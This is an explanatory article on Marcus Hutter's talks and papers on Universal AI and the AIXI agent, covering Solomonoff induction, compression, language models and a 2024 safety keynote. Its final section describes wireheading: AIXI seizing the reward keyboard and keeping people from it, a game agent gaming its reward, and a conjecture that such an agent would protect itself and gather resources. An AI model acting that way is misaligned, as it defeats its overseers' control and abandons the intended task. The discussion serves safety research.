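# Marcus Hutter's Interviews and Talks on Universal AI and Superintelligence

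## Hutter's talks and the theory they explain

Marcus Hutter is a computer scientist known for Universal AI, a mathematical theory of general intelligence, and for AIXI, the idealised agent at its centre. He is a senior researcher at Google DeepMind in London and an honorary professor at the Australian National University in Canberra. *HomePage of Marcus Hutter* lists a doctorate in physics from LMU Munich, a habilitation in informatics from TU Munich, earlier posts at the Swiss institute IDSIA and the Australian centre NICTA, and a move to DeepMind in 2019. He has worked on the theory since 2000 and published books about it in 2005 and 2024. He also runs a 500,000-euro prize for compressing text from Wikipedia.

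Universal AI describes an agent, called AIXI, that learns to act well in any computable environment, meaning one whose behaviour a computer program could reproduce. AIXI considers every such program that fits its experience, gives shorter ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can carry out that calculation exactly. AIXI appeals to Hutter because it is fully defined, so mathematicians can prove things about it before anyone can build anything like it.

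### The record, 2009 to 2026

*Lectures by Marcus Hutter* links to recordings of his talks up to 2022 and gives their lengths. The date of the earliest talk below comes from The New Atlantis (2009), a magazine whose writer covered that year's Singularity Summit live and with some scorn. Hutter's slides from ISTAS 2016, *Unifying Foundations of Intelligent Agents*, are on the website of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. The Cartesian Cafe's *Marcus Hutter* (2024) is a whiteboard conversation of about three hours with the podcast's host, Timothy Nguyen. Gradient Institute's *Australian AI Safety Forum 2024* (2024) gives the dates of the forum where Hutter gave the Sydney keynote. The later entries are based on announcements by the hosts: AIML (2025), a machine learning institute in Adelaide; the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute, in *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science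 of AI Safety’* (2025); and the University of Cambridge, in *Applications of Algorithmic Information Theory* (2026).

| Date | Occasion | Title or subject | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 2009 | Singularity Summit | Foundations of Intelligent Agents | 20-minute recording, live press report |
| 2010 | AGI 2010 | Universal Artificial Intelligence | 75-minute recording |
| 2012 | Singularity Summit Australia | Can Intelligence Explode?, and a longer Foundations of Intelligent Agents | Two one-hour recordings |
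| 2013 | IJCAI workshop, Beijing | Soft Aspects of Hard Intelligence | One-hour recording plus 30 minutes of questions |
| 2013 | AGI 2013, Beijing | Uncertainty & Induction in AGI | 34-minute recording |
| 2016 | ISTAS | Unifying Foundations of Intelligent Agents | Slides |
| 2022 | SIG-ML&DS, London | Foundations of Induction | Two-hour recording |
| 10 May 2024 | The Cartesian Cafe | Universal AI and Solomonoff induction | Recording, timed chapter list |
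| 7–8 November 2024 | Australian AI Safety Forum, Sydney | ASI Safety via AIXI | Video, condensed transcript |
| 12 November 2025 | AIML, Adelaide | Universal AI | Abstract |
| 14 and 17 November 2025 | Sydney Mathematical Research Institute | Universal Algorithmic Intelligence, with a separate question session | Recordings, abstract |
| 18 February 2026 | University of Cambridge | Applications of Algorithmic Information Theory | Abstract |

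The transcript of the 2024 keynote comes from a forum thread, *Principled discussion of ASI safety by Marcus Hutter*. It compresses a 40-minute talk into a few pages, so it is a guide to Hutter's argument but only approximates his wording.

### Why define intelligence first

Hutter told the Sydney audience that he started out dissatisfied with AI research because everyone talked about intelligent systems but nobody said what intelligence was. He asked how you can develop something if you don't know what it is technically. He also cited a quotation he likes, to the effect that words can express anything equations can, but much of what people say in words can't be put into equations because it is nonsense.

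Hutter makes the argument at greater length in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012). He calls the lack of agreement about intelligence the key problem of AI and says it has held the field back by causing circular disputes. He compares it to Russell's paradox, a contradiction in early set theory that shook mathematics until formal axioms removed it. He thinks researchers avoid the question because it is old, hard and politically charged, and because people who build narrow applications don't need an answer. A formal measure would let researchers compare approaches and judge progress objectively.

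Hutter grants that human intelligence is too messy for a short definition, but he denies that ideal rational behaviour is. He draws analogies with fractals and chemistry. Repeating the one-line rule z → z² + c produces an endlessly detailed fractal, and the complexity of chemistry comes out of a compact physical theory. These analogies show only that simple rules can have complicated results, but that is enough to answer someone who thinks a definition impossible, and Hutter uses them for little more. If something such as consciousness can never be formalised, he would still study the best formal substitute available.

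Hutter's appeal to history is less convincing. In his course slides, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, he observes that most disciplines begin informally and become rigorous with time, citing energy, temperature, probability and the infinitesimal calculus. But in these cases the rigorous definition came after a great deal of successful work without it. Engineers built steam engines before they had thermodynamics, for example. AI seems to have developed the same way. The organisers at the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute wrote in 2025 that people now buy and sell some aspects of intelligence by the token, while understanding of what neural networks do remains limited. So the claim that one cannot build what one has not defined is too strong. The argument works much better when applied to proof, as Hutter applied it in Sydney, because nobody can prove a theorem about the safety of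 a superintelligence without first defining it.

### Seven ingredients

In the same keynote Hutter presented Universal AI as a recipe with seven ingredients. A weather problem makes them easier to follow. Suppose the sun has shone for seven days. One program prints "sun" every day. Another prints "sun" for seven days and "rain" from then on. Both fit everything seen so far. (The course slides have a similar pair: all emeralds are green, or all emeralds found until 2020 are green and later ones are blue.)

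Ockham's razor is the rule of choosing the simplest theory consistent with the data. It favours permanent sun. It is also why people continue 1, 2, 3, 4 with 5, although Hutter gives a fourth-degree polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 29.

Epicurus's principle, by contrast, is to keep every explanation that fits, because a complicated one might be true. The theory reconciles the two principles by keeping every hypothesis and giving the simple ones more weight.

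That requires a numerical measure of simplicity, and Kolmogorov complexity provides one. The complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The rain program has to contain an instruction to switch and the day to do it, so it should be longer. No algorithm can compute this length in general, but ordinary file compressors approximate it. The University of Cambridge abstract describes how such approximations have been used to reconstruct family trees of languages and species. In one case, which the course slides credit to Cilibrasi and Vitányi, the input was the mitochondrial DNA of 24 mammals.

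Length depends on the programming language, which is why the recipe includes a universal computer, a machine that can imitate any other. If $K_T(x)$ is the complexity of $x$ on machine $T$ and $K_U(x)$ its complexity on the universal machine $U$, then

$$K_U(x) \le K_T(x) + c_T$$

where $c_T$ is the length of a translator from $T$ to $U$ and is the same for every $x$. Hutter concludes that the choice of universal machine does not matter much. For long objects that is right. For short ones the constant can swamp everything else, and disputes about how good AIXI really is turn on this.

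Under Bayes' rule, when data arrive, the new weight of each hypothesis is proportional to its old weight times the probability it assigned to those data. If a program predicted sun with certainty, its weight drops to zero at the first rain. The rule does not determine the initial weights.

Solomonoff induction fills that gap by giving each hypothesis a starting weight of 2 to the power of minus its complexity, so each extra bit halves the weight. Another way to see this is to feed a universal computer coin flips instead of a written program, so that any particular program of $\ell$ bits turns up with probability $2^{-\ell}$. $M(x)$ is the probability that the output begins with the sequence $x$, and the predicted probability that $y$ comes next is $M(xy)/M(x)$. Hutter regards this as the optimal solution to the prediction problem.

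The last ingredient, sequential decision theory, turns forecasts into actions. When the world's probabilities are known, it selects the action with the highest expected reward over the whole future. Looking ahead matters because early actions change later situations, as in chess. AIXI replaces the known probabilities with Solomonoff's weighted hypotheses.

A single decision shows the weights at work. Hutter gives a table of losses for a person leaving the house. An umbrella costs 0.1 in sunshine and 0.3 in rain; sunglasses cost nothing in sunshine and 1 in rain. Let the permanent-sun program be 3 bits long and the rain program 5 bits (real programs are far longer, but the arithmetic is the same). Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, a ratio of four to one, so the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.2. The expected losses are

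- umbrella: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.14
- sunglasses: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20

The agent takes the umbrella, even though the likelier hypothesis predicts sun. With so short a history, one more bit of program length is enough to change this choice. If the rain program were one bit longer, its weight would fall to 1/64 and the chance of rain to 1/9. The umbrella would then have an expected loss of about 0.122 and the sunglasses about 0.111, so the agent would take the sunglasses.

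### The measure and the agent

Hutter and Shane Legg, then a colleague at IDSIA, characterised intelligence informally as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their universal intelligence measure turns that into a score:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, the rule that maps everything it has seen and done to its next action. An environment $\mu$ is a rule that returns an observation and a reward after each action. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, and the sum runs over all computable environments. (Total reward must have an upper limit, or the sum may be infinite.) The score $\Upsilon$ (upsilon) is high for an agent that does well in many environments, especially simple ones.

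A specialist therefore scores badly. According to a 2005 *New Scientist* report that Hutter reproduces in *Marcus Hutter in the Press*, the chess computer Deep Blue would rank below a generalist learning algorithm. Legg acknowledged in the same report that researchers would first have to agree on how complex each environment is, and that this would not be easy.

AIXI is by construction the most intelligent agent, because it has the highest possible $\Upsilon$, so anyone who doubts that it is the most intelligent has to dispute the measure. Hutter defends the measure partly by arguing that AIXI has the traits people associate with intelligence. In *Principled discussion of ASI safety by Marcus Hutter* he appears to treat this as shown, and adds that nobody has found a flaw in the definition. He was more guarded in 2012, when he went through the traits one by one and wrote that his 2005 book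 had proved some of the claims but that most still awaited treatment. For instance, he expected AIXI to be creative but had not formalised creativity. He still qualified the claim in 2016, writing "all(?)" in the heading of a slide.

The agent itself fits on one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

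Time is divided into cycles, where $k$ is the current cycle and $m$ is the last in the agent's life. In each cycle the agent takes an action $a$, perhaps a limb movement, and receives an observation $o$, perhaps a camera image, together with a reward $r$. Rewards can be rare, as in chess, where the agent might get +1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 the rest of the time. $U$ is the universal computer, $q$ a program that might be the environment, and $\ell(q)$ its length in bits.

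The equation is easiest to read from the right. For each complete history the agent might live through, the last sum adds up the weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$ of all programs that, given the agent's actions, would print exactly the observations and rewards of that history. Programs that contradict what has already happened contribute nothing, and AIXI learns by eliminating them. The square bracket holds the reward still to come. The remaining sums average over what the environment might do, and each max assumes that the agent will choose as well as it can at that point. The sums and maxes alternate because the agent sees each observation before it has to act again. Finally, argmax returns the best action instead of its value.

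The umbrella problem is the case $k = m$, with one choice left and reward equal to minus the loss. The formula uses the weights 1/8 and 1/32 without scaling them to add up to 1, which doesn't change which action is best. Random environments need no separate treatment, since Hutter regards them as mixtures of deterministic ones.

He describes AIXI as limit-computable. A machine could produce better and better estimates of what each action is worth, but it could never announce that it had finished. (If two actions are worth exactly the same, the estimates may go on switching between them for ever.)

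### From conceptual problems to computational ones

Hutter's press page has a summary of the theory from 2000–2004, in which he says that it reduces the conceptual problems of AI to purely computational ones. He means that the question "what should an intelligent agent do?" now has an exact answer, and the remaining work is to approximate it with limited time and memory.

Hutter's main practical evidence is MC-AIXI-CTW, a program by Veness and colleagues. It samples possible futures instead of searching all of them, and uses a prediction method from data compression instead of considering every computable hypothesis. The same program learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simplified poker by trial and error, without knowing the rules. Hutter wrote in 2012 that this finally muted the complaint that Universal AI was only a theory. The program did show that a working learner could be built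 from the formula, but the games were small, and its designers had to invent shortcuts that don't follow from the formula.

The word "all", which Hutter adds in the later abstracts, is harder to defend. AIXI's designers must still decide what to reward and how long a lifetime to plan for. The lifetime matters because, as Hutter notes, an immortal agent can be lazy, since it can always put off its work. His 2012 overview also lists social questions, such as whether a pure reward maximiser would be friendly or a psychopath, and whether self-preservation has to be innate. He calls many of these essentially unexplored, and he leaves consciousness to philosophers. His partial answer is that a formally defined agent allows mathematicians to pose such questions exactly and perhaps settle them. That is a reason to have the definition, but he still leaves some of the conceptual work to be done. His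 own wording is sometimes more modest than the slogan. In 2012 he put "solution" in quotation marks and called AIXI more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm.

### The same talk in 2009, 2016 and 2025

Hutter has given this presentation for a long time with few changes. According to The New Atlantis, at the 2009 summit he spent about ten minutes on Ockham's razor, induction and Turing machines, then added decision theory and a general model of an agent. He then discussed whether such an agent would take drugs, procreate, commit suicide or improve itself. He presented AIXI as the optimal program and therefore an upper bound on intelligence. The magazine's writer questioned how much anyone could learn from such a formalism, given the limits on what is computable.

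The 2016 slides follow the same order, down to a page on drugs, procreation, suicide and self-improvement. In the abstract, Hutter presents an "elegant parameter-free theory of an optimal reinforcement learning agent" that has essentially all aspects of rational intelligence. The abstract that AIML published for Adelaide in November 2025 repeats that phrase word for word. It also repeats the sentence about reducing conceptual problems to computational questions and, like the 2016 abstract, ends with approximations and applications of a "modern top-down approach to AI". It adds, among other things, general optimality results, variants of AIXI that seek knowledge or are optimistic about the unknown, and feature reinforcement learning, which was already in the 2009 talk.

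The opening of Hutter's talks has changed. In 2016 he began with the centuries-old dream of artificial devices that match or outperform human intelligence, using a sentence almost unchanged from the preface to his 2005 book. In 2025 he began with the great interest in building systems that approach and ultimately exceed human intelligence, and called Universal AI a mathematical theory of machine superintelligence.

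His biographies show the same shift. IDSIA (2009) introduced him as the developer of the first sound and complete theory of AI, and the Adelaide version calls it a theory of "super-intelligent machines (ASI)". He explained the terms in Sydney, warning that he uses them loosely. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly at human level, sometimes a little above or below. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is far beyond that, as humans are beyond chimpanzees. On that usage AIXI counts as ASI, and the chapter list of The Cartesian Cafe includes a clarification of this point at two hours and twelve minutes, although the episode's description still presents AIXI as a mathematical form of AGI. The agent itself has not changed, and Hutter's older course slides already gave the goal of AGI research as building "general-purpose Super-Intelligences".

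## Prediction, compression and language models in the Cartesian Cafe interview

In their Cartesian Cafe conversation of 10 May 2024, Hutter and Timothy Nguyen discuss prediction for an hour and a half before turning to agents. The episode's chapter list starts with Laplace's rule and builds up to Solomonoff induction, which AIXI uses to form its beliefs about the world. This order suits the subject, because Hutter's strongest theorems are about prediction. They hold for a forecaster that only observes, but some of them fail for an agent whose actions affect what it observes.

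### From Laplace's rule to a general bound

Suppose something with an unknown success rate has succeeded in all three of its trials. Laplace's rule assumes that every rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely before the trials. After $s$ successes in $n$ trials, Bayes' rule then gives a probability of $(s+1)/(n+2)$ that the next trial succeeds, which here is 4/5. Krichevsky and Trofimov's KT estimator starts with more weight on rates close to 0 or 1 and gives $(s+\tfrac12)/(n+1)$, which here is 7/8. Laplace's rule is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, while the KT estimator adds half of each.

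Which rule does better depends on the data. Laplace's rule gave the three successes probabilities of 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, so it gave the whole run 1/4. KT gave the run 1/2 × 3/4 × 5/6 = 5/16. For a success followed by a failure, Laplace's rule gives the higher probability, 1/6 against KT's 1/8. The probabilities of all sequences of a given length add up to 1, so a rule that gives more probability to lopsided sequences must give less to mixed ones.

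The general theory replaces the success rates with any list of hypotheses. Each hypothesis $\nu$ has a prior weight $w_\nu$, and the forecaster predicts with the weighted average $\xi(x)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x)$. Let $\mu$ be the true hypothesis. Since $\mu$ is one of the terms in the sum, $\xi(x)\ge w_\mu\,\mu(x)$ for every sequence $x$, and therefore

$$\ln\frac{\mu(x)}{\xi(x)}\le\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}$$

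This holds for sequences of any length. The average of the left side over the sequences that $\mu$ generates is the total relative entropy, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is a sum of one term per prediction, and each term is at least the expected squared error of that prediction. So the total expected squared error over all time is at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)$.

With 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, the limit is ln 1,024, or about 6.9 nats, the natural-logarithm equivalent of 10 bits. If a rain forecast is off by at least 0.1 on some day, rain and no rain each contribute at least 0.01 to the squared error, so that day adds at least 0.02 to the total. The expected number of such days is therefore at most about 346, however long the forecasts continue. If the hypotheses are deterministic and the forecaster follows the weighted majority, it makes at most ten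 mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half the remaining weight.

A continuous range of success rates needs a different bound, because each single rate has a prior weight of zero, which makes $\ln(1/w)$ infinite. The total error can then grow without limit, but only with the logarithm of the number of trials. After 1,000 successes in a row, Laplace's rule has used about 10 bits more than a predictor that knew the rate, and KT about 5.8 bits more.

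With Solomonoff's weights of about $2^{-K(\mu)}$, the bound becomes $K(\mu)\ln 2$. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) expresses this in terms of program length, stating that if a data stream's shortest program is $N$ bits long, Solomonoff induction makes fewer than $N$ errors and then predicts the rest perfectly. But there is no way to know when the last error has occurred, because a short program can print "sun" for a million days and then switch to "rain".

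Hutter's 2005 book extends the result to decisions. Suppose each decision leads to a loss between 0 and 1, and let $L$ be the total expected loss of someone who knows the true probabilities. For someone who uses the mixture instead, the total expected loss is at most $2D+2\sqrt{LD}$ higher, where $D=\ln(1/w_\mu)$. With 1,024 hypotheses and $L$ = 10,000, this bound is about 540, or 5 per cent of $L$. The proof assumes that the decisions do not influence the data, just as carrying an umbrella does not influence the weather.

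### Compression and the Hutter Prize

Good prediction and good compression are the same problem. Arithmetic coding turns a forecaster's probabilities into a compressed file, using $-\log_2 p$ bits for a symbol that had probability $p$, plus a bit or two for the whole file. The three successes take 2 bits under Laplace's rule and 1.68 under KT. Conversely, a compressor that shrinks $x$ to $\ell(x)$ bits implies a probability of about $2^{-\ell(x)}$ for $x$. The bound for 1,024 hypotheses means that someone who doesn't know which hypothesis is true needs on average at most 10 more bits to encode the data than someone who does, and 10 bits is also the length needed to name one of the 1,024 hypotheses.

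Hutter has offered prize money based on this equivalence since 2006. According to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, contestants must compress enwik9, a one-gigabyte extract from Wikipedia, without losing any data. The size of the decompressor counts towards the total, since otherwise a contestant could hide the text inside it. The program must run in under 50 hours, use less than 10 gigabytes of memory and beat the record by at least 1 per cent.

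In April 2026 the record in the prize's table was 110,793,128 bytes, which Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll reached on 3 September 2024 with a program called fx2-cmix. That is about 0.89 bits per character of the original. They improved on the previous record by 1.59 per cent and received the same percentage of the 500,000-euro fund, or 7,950 euros. The eight awards since 2006 total 37,895 euros. Progress has been slow, with the record only 5 per cent below the July 2019 baseline.

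The prize's rationale is that a compressor has to find regularities, so a better one must be smarter, and the best possible one would "understand" everything in the text. The score is objective, but it is less clear what a better score means, because the file never changes. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, suspects that the more recent entries overfit enwik9, and asks whether a system that scores better is really more intelligent.

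The rules also exclude the systems that have made prediction so useful. A language model with a billion parameters of two bytes each takes up two gigabytes, twice the size of the file it must compress. *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) found that large pretrained models compress data very well, but do worse than standard compressors once their parameters count towards the total size. Counting the parameters is right for approximating the Kolmogorov complexity of one file, but it makes less sense for testing progress towards AGI, because people use the same parameters for many other tasks.

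In the abstract of his talk in Cambridge on 18 February 2026, published by the University of Cambridge, Hutter turned to practical uses. He wrote that the greatest practical success of the field probably came from the universal similarity metric, a way to measure how much two objects have in common. In practice people approximate it with the file size $C$ that an ordinary compressor such as zip produces:

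$$\mathrm{NCD}(x,y)=\frac{C(xy)-\min\{C(x),C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x),C(y)\}}$$

Suppose two texts compress to 100 and 120 kilobytes separately, and to 150 when joined. Their normalized compression distance is (150 − 100)/120, or about 0.42. If they had nothing in common, the joint file would take 220 kilobytes and the distance would be 1. The family trees of languages and species came from tables of such distances, with no knowledge of grammar or genetics. Hutter's other main example was the minimum description length principle, which selects the model that minimises the combined length of the model and the data encoded using it. He also mentioned applications in physics, economics and cognitive science.

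### Language models as approximate universal predictors

About thirteen minutes of the Cartesian Cafe recording deal with large language models and how to use them to emulate Solomonoff induction. Hutter had discussed such models in public before, on a 2020 panel about GPT-3 and AGI that he lists on his homepage. The technical argument is in his papers. During training, a model receives a penalty of $-\log p$ for each next symbol, where $p$ is the probability it gave that symbol, and the total penalty is the length of the compressed text. If each training sequence comes from a randomly drawn task and the model isn't told which, the Bayesian mixture over the tasks has the lowest possible average penalty. To match it, a model must infer from the text so far which task it is probably facing, without changing its parameters, which researchers call in-context learning.

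If the tasks are random programs on a universal computer, the mixture is Solomonoff's. Grau-Moya and colleagues, with Hutter as one of four joint first authors, generated such tasks using BrainPhoque, a small universal language they built with seven instructions. They ran random programs for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, producing outputs of up to 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. They trained five kinds of neural network in three sizes on these outputs, each for 500,000 rounds of 128 sequences. For comparison, they trained other networks on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, and on random sources with limited memory. The optimal predictor for the limited-memory sources is context tree weighting, which averages over all possible memory structures and is the method behind the MC-AIXI-CTW program.

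The largest transformer matched the optimal predictor on the limited-memory sources, and the largest LSTM, an older type of network, came close. Larger networks generally did better on all three kinds of data. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, the transformers failed and the LSTMs did best. Networks trained only on random programs transferred some of their skill to the other tasks. The paper calls this transfer remarkable, although the caption to the results describes the transformers' gain in accuracy on the algorithmic tasks as small.

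The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce something close to Bayesian averaging over programs when the programs are simple. It doesn't show that the networks are universal, and Grau-Moya and colleagues don't guarantee that they are. They suggest that the in-context abilities of large language models may be a sign that the models roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026), a review that Hutter co-wrote, makes this idea its main argument, saying that training on diverse text teaches a model to compress algorithmically and so to infer the task from its context.

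*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) stresses that computable functions can approach Solomonoff's probabilities ever more closely, but every computable predictor has sequences that defeat it. A program can run the predictor and always output the symbol to which it gives the lower probability. On that sequence, the predictor loses at least one bit at every step, while a rival that confidently predicts the opposite loses very little. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) makes this point and adds that the rival needs only about as much computing time as the predictor. According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg concluded in 2018 that no computable approximation can keep any of the ideal's optimality properties.

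In October 2026, *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) gave a more useful answer. It considers a predictor whose average penalty in training is within $\eta$ bits of the best possible. In a single environment of prior weight $w$, this predictor's extra error over the ideal predictor can be as large as about $\eta/w$. Averaged over environments in proportion to their prior weights, the extra error is at most $\eta\ln 2$. For example, if $\eta$ is 0.01 and an environment has a complexity of 30 bits, the ideal predictor's total error there is at most about 21, while the approximate predictor's could be on the order of ten million. The average error over all environments rises by at most 0.007.

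The proof shows how both can be true. It uses a predictor that guesses at random for a long time after an opening passage that hardly ever occurs in training. This adds almost nothing to the predictor's average error, but it ruins the predictions in the one environment that always begins with that passage. Li and Teng think this helps explain why language models do well on benchmarks and still fail on rare tasks. They also show that giving a neglected family of tasks a larger share of the training data improves the guarantee for that family.

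The comparison with Solomonoff induction explains a good deal about language models' typical performance, but Solomonoff induction's guarantee for every computable environment does not carry over to them. The comparison may also be too easy to make. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that every computable prediction method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction on some universal computer, so calling a system an approximation means little unless the universal computer is specified.

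### Which universal computer?

For prediction, the choice of universal computer adds at most $c\ln 2$ to the error bound, where $c$ is the length of the translator between the two machines. Data can make up for a bad choice because they keep arriving whatever the forecaster believes. The guarantee is weaker for an approximate predictor. When the predictor is trained with one machine and tested with another, Li and Teng's guarantee contains the term $4^{c}\eta$, where $4^{c}$ is about a trillion for a translator of only 20 bits.

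An agent may never recover from a bad prior. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Hutter and Jan Leike, then his doctoral student, constructed universal computers on which AIXI behaves absurdly. One construction gives a very short program to a world in which leaving a certain routine ends all reward forever. Suppose AIXI gives this world a probability of 99 per cent, the routine earns a reward of 0.1 per step, and the maximum reward is 1 per step. AIXI then expects at most 0.01 per step from leaving the routine, so it stays. While it stays, the imaginary world and the real one look alike, so its false belief never loses any weight, whereas a forecaster would have learned the truth by watching someone else leave the routine.

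The same paper undermines the intelligence measure as an absolute standard, because changing the universal computer can bring AIXI's score close to the minimum or an arbitrary computable policy's score close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter also showed that Pareto optimality, which Hutter had earlier proved for AIXI, does not distinguish it from other policies. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Every policy is Pareto optimal here, since for each one there is a computable environment that rewards exactly that behaviour. They concluded that AIXI is a theory relative to the choice of universal computer, although it might still serve as a gold standard for AI.

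The formula defines a different measure of intelligence for every universal computer, and Hutter's own paper showed that the choice of measure can completely change which agents count as intelligent. This makes it hard to accept his claim in Sydney nine years later that nobody had yet found a hole in the definition, though he is right in the sense that the formula contains no contradiction.

One reply is that the machines in the 2015 paper are contrived, and someone who picked an ordinary programming language would be unlikely to build in a world of eternal punishment by accident. That is plausible, but it needs an account of which machines are natural, and *Solomonoff induction* leaves open whether a good argument for one exists. Another reply is to give the agent a long record of other agents' experience before it acts, which helps only if some of them left the routine.

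Another reply is to choose the machine deliberately. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that drawing programs from almost any computable distribution, instead of by coin flips, still gives Solomonoff's prior for some universal computer. They would like a distribution that favours programs relevant to human tasks, and they note that language models already have this advantage because people wrote their training text. Choosing the machine this way addresses the practical difficulty, but it gives up the claim to neutrality.

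The most convincing reply is to change the agent. The interview has a chapter on alternatives to AIXI, including Thompson sampling. A Thompson sampling agent picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current belief, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Eventually it picks a hypothesis on which leaving the routine is safe, and learns by leaving whether that is true. AIXI has no guarantee of eventually doing as well as if it had known the environment, but Leike, Hutter and others proved in 2016 that Thompson sampling agents do under certain conditions (roughly, that mistakes are recoverable).

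### Several agents and the grain of truth

All the bounds so far require the truth to be among the hypotheses, with a positive weight. This fails when two AIXI agents share a world, because each is part of the other's environment, and AIXI is incomputable while the hypotheses cover only computable environments. Adding AIXI to the hypotheses doesn't help, because an agent that reasons about a larger class of environments tends to fall outside that class too. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised the general problem in 1993 of finding a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class, so that every player's beliefs include a "grain of truth" about the others.

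Small examples are easy to find. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives one from Kalai and Lehrer. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, every strategy cooperates until a chosen date or until someone defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. Whatever a player believes about the other's date, the best response is another strategy of this kind. But the example covers only one game, which the players already know.

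The solution for a large class uses a reflective oracle, which every player can consult. A player asks whether a given program will produce a certain output with a probability above $p$. The oracle answers correctly if the probability is above or below $p$, and may answer at random if it is exactly $p$. The random answers prevent a paradox that would arise if, for example, a program queried the oracle about whether it was more likely than not to output A, and then did the opposite. A definite yes or no would be wrong, but if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs A exactly half the time and there is no contradiction. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, as AIXI is.

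With such an oracle, Wyeth and colleagues construct a class that contains all computable strategies and the best responses to beliefs about the class. They prove that players in any computable game can use limit-computable strategies, based on Thompson sampling, such that for any margin $\varepsilon$, the probability that a player's strategy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best response to the others tends to 1. This holds even if the players don't know the game's rules at the start. Strategies that are all best responses to one another form a Nash equilibrium.

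The interview's chapter list mentions a positive solution that guarantees convergence to Nash equilibria, but this was premature for the original problem. Leike and colleagues had published a solution in 2016. According to the 2025 paper, which Leike also co-wrote, the earlier version did not correctly state or prove the answer to Kalai and Lehrer's question about Bayesian players in a known repeated game. The 2025 paper includes that proof.

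Its assumptions are still strong. All the players consult the same oracle, which is a demanding requirement for agents that different people have built separately. The convergence theorem also sets no limit on how long the players may take to converge. An equilibrium can also be a bad outcome. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players who always defect are each giving the best response to the other.

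## Making a superintelligent agent safe: the 2024 Sydney keynote

Hutter was the last speaker at the Australian AI Safety Forum, and he began "ASI Safety via AIXI" by remarking that no earlier speaker seemed to have mentioned superintelligence. He set aside social and economic harms and focused on the risks that come from a superintelligent agent itself. He said he also wanted to touch on the agent's own safety, because it might one day be conscious and people might then grant it moral standing, and because an agent that blows up could be dangerous to others in any case.

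Hutter believes AIXI may still be the only model of superintelligence precise enough for proofs about safety. The remedies he presented come from papers he wrote with students and colleagues, mostly between 2016 and 2021. Each paper changes AIXI or its surroundings to remove one danger, under assumptions he had little time to explain in a 40-minute talk.

### Wireheading

Hutter compares wireheading, an agent's tampering with its own rewards or observations, to people taking drugs. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) explain why AIXI would do it. Suppose a person rewards AIXI by pressing a key on a computer. One of AIXI's hypotheses is that its reward depends on which key someone presses. This is true, so it will probably come to dominate AIXI's beliefs. Doing the task is then only one way to get the key pressed, and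 if AIXI can find a way to seize the keyboard and keep people away from it for good, that plan has the highest expected reward.

An agent might instead try to learn which rewards to distrust. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the true reward intended by the designers from the reward the agent observes. In one real case, an agent in a boat-racing game scored highly by circling to hit the same targets, while losing every race.

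Their first theorem shows that no agent's worst-case loss can be less than half that of the worst possible agent, unless the designers know something about how the rewards go wrong. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1. For any world, one can describe a mirror world in which each true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$, while errors in the reward channel make the observed rewards exactly the same. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step, so it cannot do well in both.

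One remedy is to optimise less hard. Suppose there are 1,000 situations in which the agent could settle, at most 10 of them have corrupted rewards, and at least 100 have a true reward of 0.9 or more. An agent that looks for the highest observed reward may well settle in a corrupted situation with a true reward of zero. Another picks at random among all situations with an observed reward of at least 0.9. At least 90 of these are genuine and at most 10 are corrupted, so its expected true reward is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. (In the condensed transcript, Hutter randomises the reward functions, but in the paper the agent's choice is random.) The method depends on good situations far outnumbering corrupted ones, which is plausible for faulty sensors but less so for an agent clever enough to create new ways of corrupting its reward.

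Hutter doubts that wireheading would make an agent harmless. He conjectured that a wireheading superintelligence would still protect itself and acquire resources, and invited ambitious PhD students to prove or disprove this. A contributor to the forum thread with the transcript guessed instead that the agent would simplify itself until only a feedback loop remained, which would need almost no resources and amount to suicide in eternal bliss.

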